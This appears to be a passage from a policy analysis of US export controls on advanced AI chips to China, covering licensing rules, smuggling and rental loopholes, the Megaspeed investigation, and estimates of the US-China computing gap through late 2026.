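| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| Middle (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The A100 and H100 figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications, and the H20 figures come from specifications that circulated in the trade press.

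| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 | Upper level |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Upper level |
| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.91 | Below both levels |

The H20 falls outside the first middle-level test because its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400. Its TPP is high enough for the second test, but its density is 9 percent below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia kept the density low by using the large H100 design with much of its processing capacity switched off. A chip with the same TPP but an area under 740 square millimeters would have needed a license. The rule therefore made the H20 wasteful to produce, because the chip uses almost as much silicon as one nearly seven times as powerful.

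TPP also understated how useful the H20 was. When a trained AI model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the chip can work. The H20's memory could move about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the standard H100's 3,350, and its connections to other chips were as fast as the H100's. The 1991 supercomputer formula had the same weakness.

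### Advance notice for mid-range chips

Exporters could sell some chips above the limits without a license if they told BIS first. The exception covered middle-level data-center chips. It also covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were not designed or marketed for data centers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). This second group includes the most powerful gaming cards.

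Before a sale to China or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter files a notice through BIS's online licensing system. The notice describes the chips and names the parties, much as a license application does. The exporter must already have a written purchase order unless it is sending samples. BIS then has 25 days to clear the sale or tell the exporter to apply for a license. The exception does not cover military customers, and the exporter is responsible for checking for them.

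The procedure resembles the one Congress created for computers in 1997, but officials have 25 days instead of ten to check the buyer's name against intelligence. Its main weakness is that a company can avoid it by designing a slightly less powerful chip. Nvidia's H20 required no notice, so until April 2025 the company could sell it to most Chinese buyers without telling BIS who they were.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

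In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS tried to limit AI chip exports worldwide, because Chinese companies could buy chips through other countries or use them there. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed AI models.

| Tier | Countries | Access to upper-level chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No cap, if the buyer certified that it met security conditions |
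| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | A general cap for each country of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

A buyer in the middle tier could get 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against its country's allowance. The buyer had to certify its own total, because sellers could not know what it had bought elsewhere. Large cloud companies from the first tier could apply for a status that let them build data centers almost anywhere outside the third tier. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

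These caps would have required BIS to add up the purchases of more than a hundred countries from company records. Nvidia and several middle-tier governments objected to the rule, and on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it.

### The H20 and a share of the revenue

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 after all. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. This time officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

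Three months later the administration reversed its decision and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August President Trump said Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing this.

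The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. The payment to the Treasury in August also did not reduce the risk that had led the government to restrict the H20 in April, which was that the chip would be used in a Chinese supercomputer. The government could reasonably have concluded that this risk was smaller than it had thought, but it published no assessment to support this.

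### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell "approved customers" in China the H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS would now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

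By Nvidia's figures, the H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is more than three times the level at which the upper level of control begins, and nearly seven times that of the H20. AMD's MI325X comes much closer to the 2026 limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. BIS had set its 2022 limits just low enough to cover the A100, but it set the 2026 limits just high enough for the MI325X to fall under them.

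The applicant had to meet a long list of conditions:

| Condition | Who supplies the evidence |
|---|---|
| The chip performs as the application states | An independent American laboratory, which tests a sample from every shipment |
| China and Macau get no more than half as much of the product, measured in TPP, as US customers | The applicant, from its sales records |
| The exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them | The applicant |
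| No military or weapons use, and no remote access for barred users | The applicant, relying partly on the buyer |
| Security of the building, screening of cloud customers and a list of remote users in China and seven other countries | Mostly the buyer, through the applicant |

A buyer that rented out computing also had to promise not to give undisclosed users model weights trained on the chips without BIS's permission. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thought appropriate, but the rule required an independent check only of the chips' performance. That check helped enforce the limits, though nobody had seriously accused Nvidia of misstating what its chips could do. It was harder to establish who would use the chips and for what, and for that BIS depended on statements the seller had collected from its customer.

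ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warned companies about the burden of collecting the information needed to apply. BIS estimated that the change would bring 100 more applications a year and add about 28 hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which is hard to believe.

Applications to send the chips directly from another country still faced a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. Chips made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States, where the laboratory could test them and the government could collect a 25 percent import tariff. The tariff may have been a way around the ban on taxing exports.

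### What BIS approved

In November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing data. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approvals covered December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

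All four companies were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that the January rule imposed significant additional security requirements. The Pentagon's list is separate from BIS's definition of a military end user, so the approvals may have been lawful. But a seller who certifies that a listed company is not a military end user contradicts, or at least heavily qualifies, the Pentagon's judgment.

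The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, BIS may have scrutinized the conditions less than the text of the rule implies.

### The arguments over selling

Supporters mostly argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American suppliers. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Developers write software for a particular maker's chips and find it hard to switch, so a Chinese company that keeps buying from Nvidia gives Chinese chipmakers less money and less help improving their products. Kessler said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen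 the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS.

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had a large financial interest in selling to China, and the 15 and 25 percent arrangements gave the government one too.

Opponents argued that the chips would strengthen China's military and its most advanced AI models. In July 2025 a group of former officials and policy experts, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was a powerful aid to China's frontier AI. They pointed to its strength in running trained models, which TPP does not capture. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, prominently criticized the H200 decision. John Moolenaar,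 the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His remark appeared in a statement welcoming a later rule on remote access (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Some public evidence supports the military argument, though not much of it concerns AI chips. The 2022 rule cites China's National University of Defense Technology, which used American processors to build two supercomputers. US officials believed the supercomputers were used in work on nuclear explosives. The argument about frontier AI depends less on such evidence, because Chinese developers clearly wanted the chips to build better models, and a general-purpose model can serve military users as well as civilian ones.

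The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly China could replace American chips. Selling would give China computing power it could not otherwise get if good Chinese chips were many years away, but if they were close, American companies would lose sales by refusing and would delay China only briefly. The dependence argument also assumes that China's government will let its companies depend on American chips, which it was reluctant to do. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed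 chips in the quarter that ended in October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said it was no longer shipping them and did not explain why.

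## 2024 to December 2026: diverted chips, rented computing and what suppliers knew

While officials in Washington argued over licensed sales, Chinese companies were getting access to restricted American chips in two other ways. Traders bought chips in countries where no license was required and illegally sent them on to China. Chinese companies also rented chips in data centers abroad, which was usually legal until November 2026. In both cases, chip and server makers knew their first customer but did not always know, or ask, who would end up using the chips.

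### Resale through third countries

In many smuggling cases, a little-known company orders far more AI servers than its business seems to need, and still receives them. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, collects several examples. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro of illegally sending AI servers to China. At least $2.5 billion worth of servers reportedly went to OBON, a firm in Bangkok. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred, a mismatch anyone could have noticed without visiting the country. In Singapore, prosecutors have accused the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

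Some of the chips also appear in public records. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had no credentials for the work and bundled the chips into much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

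Kondi counted only chips that the documents named, so the true total is almost certainly much larger, though it is hard to say by how much. The highest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The firm has consistently found that more chips leave the countries that make them than it can locate in data centers outside China. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or in data centers the firm has overlooked. Most readers can't check the figure because SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers.

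Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* estimates that 1.5 gigawatts could power as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. This is probably too many if the chips are recent. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips.

SemiAnalysis has published the part of its evidence that comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China counts as a Taiwanese import in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The gap alone is not evidence of smuggling, because the category also includes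 ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. From such figures, Nanos and his co-authors estimate that at least $11 billion of AI chips reached China in 2026.

Licensed H200s would also add to the gap, because China would record them as Taiwanese even when they arrived through the United States. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, too few to account for most of the gap.

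The two SemiAnalysis figures also differ greatly in size. If every server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. These would draw roughly 280 megawatts, less than a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. The larger figure covers more years and more routes, including reexports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source, but it depends mostly on private data. The public evidence makes it very likely that smugglers moved billions of dollars' worth of chips, though the estimated total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

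### Renting chips abroad

A company that rents computing never takes possession of the chips. Its engineers send data and programs to a server in Malaysia, for example, and get the results back over the internet. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, a Chinese company therefore could not buy an H100 but could rent thousands of them. According to Grunewald, the main condition was that neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

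Rentals are even harder to count than smuggled chips because nothing passes through customs. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The US government apparently had no good figure of its own. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented chips overseas. The agency began this work after a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the practice.

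Nvidia was in a better position to know, because it chose its cloud partners and could ask them about their customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that by early November 2026 Nvidia was imposing a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business on overseas partners. The quota suggests that Chinese customers had made up a large part of some partners' business. Downing also reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million, a sign that the chips were getting harder to buy in China.

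Nanos and his co-authors point out that Chinese companies may also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners.

### Megaspeed: the public record

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of using both routes. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Press reports that Grunewald cites describe warning signs. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, who said most of the directors were based in China.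 Nvidia had nevertheless quickly made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

The best source on the investigation is a joint statement with the Commerce Department that the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. It gives this sequence:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations, after its own monitoring had turned up suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
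- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement mentions no warning from Nvidia before Commerce asked for its records. In the month of that request, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said publicly that he had seen no evidence of AI chips being diverted.

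Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges against Megaspeed or court filings in the case as of December 1. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 noted in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) that in mid-November Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign companies that need a license to receive American goods.

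### Megaspeed: allegations and replies

In November 2026 the case became a scandal when Huang acknowledged a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Almost everything beyond the joint statement comes from unnamed sources, including officials.

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Some of Megaspeed's chips went to China | Megaspeed denies smuggling or any other wrongdoing and says outside lawyers are investigating |
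| The former executive worked for Chinese intelligence | Beijing denies it, and the Justice Department has made no such finding; Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025 |
| In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS agents on the case and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission for the contact | Commerce officials say Kessler told the agents to proceed "strictly by the book" and did not direct them to share information with Nvidia |
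| Some officials thought the email could taint the case, and Commerce paused its work | Commerce says it has enforced its rules aggressively; the joint statement says only that Justice took the lead after the June inspection |

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the New York Times report that is the source for the account of the email. The agents declined to meet Nvidia and forwarded the messages to Kessler. According to the report, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause. The order of events does not prove that Nvidia stopped the Commerce investigation. Deliberate smuggling is a crime, so Justice would probably have taken over at some point anyway. But a supplier with billions of dollars in sales to a suspect should not approach the investigators through their boss, and the agents seem to have recognized this immediately.

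The location of the chips is also disputed. In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses.

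The audit gave officials information they might not have been able to collect themselves. But Nvidia was checking on its own customer, an arrangement the Bucy task force had objected to for computer sales fifty years earlier. A bad result would have embarrassed Nvidia too, so it had no reason to exaggerate the number of chips it couldn't find. The finding that chips were missing is therefore stronger evidence than the later assurance.

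Singapore was also investigating. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. The Justice Department does not comment on continuing investigations. If Singapore is right, American officials shared little information with the government best placed to inspect the company's offices and question its staff.

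On November 4, 2026, the chairs of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence asked Huang to attend a closed briefing on November 18 on how far the matter had put national security at risk. Huang stepped down as chief executive that month but returned before the end of it. By then, state officials had joined members of Congress in asking whether Nvidia had evaded the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). As in the Matrix Churchill affair, it matters both what the company concealed and what officials already knew.

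### Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek

Suppliers can also help customers use chips they already have. In January 2026 John Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about records that the House Select Committee on the CCP had obtained from Nvidia. He said the records showed that Nvidia's engineers had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to be legal to sell to China. He also said that China's military had later used DeepSeek's models.

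Moolenaar acknowledged that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave this help, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial customer. The letter therefore does not show that Nvidia knowingly helped the Chinese military. Nvidia replied that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, which would have no sensible reason to depend on American technology. The reply is reasonable about chips but doesn't address Moolenaar's complaint, which was about models. The Chinese military could run DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips and still benefit from what Nvidia's engineers taught DeepSeek.

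In this case the seller's own staff taught the buyer, which is what the Bucy Report warned about most. Such help could partly make up for the H800's slower connections, and officials would not have found it on any data sheet. They would have had to ask Nvidia how much support it was giving its Chinese customers, and the committee seems to have learned the details only by demanding company records afterward.

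### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on November 16, 2026, that took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS usually writes its own rules, so this probably reflects some loss of confidence in the agency during the Megaspeed scandal.

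The rule still controls the movement of chips but adds a forbidden end use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. An exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips or servers anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. News reports often described the rule less precisely, as treating rental as an export.

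Computing is significant above 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

This is a fairly low limit for training a large model. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings if they are "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The rule also covers changes of use after the sale, so an operator cannot buy chips for a permitted customer and later switch them to a Chinese one. It still applies if the chips are put into a foreign-made server.

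Sites without such links may still leave a gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and no exporter would necessarily know that its chips helped put the company over the limit. This would work poorly for training one large model, since the chips could not easily exchange results. It would work much better for running finished models, because each site could serve different users.

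The rule also generally requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. Lutnick had determined that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent do not need a license, but the exporter must report them to the government. BIS should therefore learn about nearly every legal shipment of these chips to the five countries through a license application or a report.

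Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily take back chips an operator has already bought, but it can threaten to restrict the operator's supply of new ones. This may be effective, since operators regularly need new chips to stay competitive.

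BIS also made several claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable", about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers had been legal. Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have a strong argument that BIS had told them rental was outside its rules. But those opinions did not suspend the catch-all rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a data center would train models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. That warning is much harder to apply to a rental to an ordinary Chinese internet company.

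### Objections from industry and partner countries

BIS issued the rule without first taking comments and will accept them until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies that the rule affects, expects the main disputes to include the 12,000,000 limit and the method of adding up linked sites. An operator with many sites must work out whether they form "a unified whole" and may have to separate the computing it provides to Chinese customers from the rest.

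Operators also have to find out who their customers are. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. Megaspeed's case shows why BIS would want these checks and how difficult they are. Kondi, a research group that specializes in such networks, found that the company had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but it could not confirm those ties. An ordinary server dealer is unlikely to do better.

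The commercial effects were quick. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects, and some operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this was presumably business that BIS wanted to stop, so not all of it is a cost of overreach. Delayed projects may also still go ahead with a license.

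American partners had protested the country limits in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the five countries named in the new rule have similar grounds for complaint. A Malaysian company must now wait for a license to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can buy without one. Singapore can also point out that its police took part in the inspection of Megaspeed and that it later asked for American help and received little. But the trade figures for Malaysia and Indonesia are hard to explain without large-scale diversion, so BIS had better reasons for singling out these two countries than for capping most of the world in 2025.

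### Finding out where the chips are

The government would depend less on paperwork if chips could report their own location. Engineers have proposed using the speed of light to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 300 kilometers away, because even light could not travel farther and back in that time. A server in Singapore could thus confirm that a chip was in or near Singapore. No chip in mainland China could pass, because it would be nearly 2,000 kilometers away or farther.

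The test can show where a chip is but not who is using it, so it would help against smuggling but do almost nothing about rental. A poor connection can also slow the reply. A smuggler can keep a chip offline, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as suspicious and send someone to check. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia could still have used the test to locate most of the 136,000 chips in a day, and officials could have concentrated on the ones that did not reply.

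In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require controlled chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized place or that someone had tampered with it. Currently, a seller that discovers a diverted chip can often choose whether to report it.

Nvidia has opposed building "kill switches" or back doors into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check needs neither, but buyers may not believe that. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking features in the H20, and foreign customers might prefer a supplier whose chips the American government cannot track. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help customers locate their chips, but a smuggler would not install it. Nvidia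 has also increased its tracking of chips in Southeast Asia, according to a November 2026 Bloomberg report that Grunewald cites.

To control rented computing, governments need different information: who the customer is. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could be used in cyberattacks. BIS had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The proposal would have covered American providers, including their data centers in the United States, which the November 2026 rule mostly does not cover. It would not have covered Megaspeed, which was not an American provider.

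Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS clear authority to control the rental of computing as well as the export of chips to a data center. The House passed it in January 2026. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, and on December 4 SemiAnalysis still listed the act as "on the way".

Location checks and customer identification would work best together, because the first shows where chips are and the second shows who is renting them. Neither would reveal what a customer does with the computing it rents. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it usually has no right to read the customer's data and often cannot tell a military project from a commercial one. To find out what the computing is used for, officials would have to ask the developers of the models.

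## What the chip controls had achieved by late 2026

The chip controls could succeed by slowing the Chinese military's use of AI, by slowing China's best AI developers, or by keeping the United States far ahead in total computing power. Any of these can happen without the others. Efficient engineers can build good models with relatively few chips, and an army that wants sixteen chips may get them even when its country is short of millions. The American lead in computing can even help Chinese developers, because the infrastructure behind it also gives their models a platform to spread (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

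By late 2026 there was good evidence that China was far behind in computing, but much less that its military was suffering for it.

### The gap in computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from public sources. Its most detailed comparison is between SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data center in the world, and Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

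Cottier and Bye began with satellite images of the cooling equipment at Horinger. The type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat a building can shed, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming that chips went into use four months after they were sold. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

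Together these chips had about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page listed the site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's capacity from 7 to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's.

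Horinger also does not show what China can make on its own. A 910C that was taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of such parts, and Epoch expects it to use up the stockpile in 2026.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch's estimates of new production. Huawei should make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million much more powerful ones. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million, or less than 4 percent. Epoch AI built up the Huawei figure from its likely supplies of memory:

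| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese manufacturers cannot yet make much high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States, according to the Hudson Institute.

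America's lead over China in total computing power is smaller than its lead in chip production, because China also uses American chips that it bought, smuggled or rented. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one.

These comparisons are mostly of operations per second, and Huawei does better on some other measures. Epoch assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much processing per dollar, but the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often matters more than processing for running trained models. Huawei also links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 for Nvidia. But Huawei's software is much less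 mature, so its chips probably trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest.

The controls help explain this gap because they keep SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have trailed Nvidia, but it could have bought better tools and memory, and its Chinese customers could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

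### How far Chinese models trail

The gap in models is much smaller. Since 2023, according to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its index, which combines many tests of ability. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but on Epoch's index they did not.

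Estimates of how far open-weight models lag, the best of which are mostly Chinese models, vary with the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, while its *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

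A lag of months does not show how much the controls contributed to it. Chinese developers had plenty of American chips for most of this period. The trading firm High-Flyer, which later founded DeepSeek, reportedly had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek then bought H800s while they were legal, and other developers rented chips abroad.

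The November 2026 rule on rented computing may provide a harder test. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The rule could also delay the next flagship model from its rival Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, into 2027. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's figure is only a forecast. But if the interval did double, that would suggest rented chips had supplied much of Moonshot's computing.

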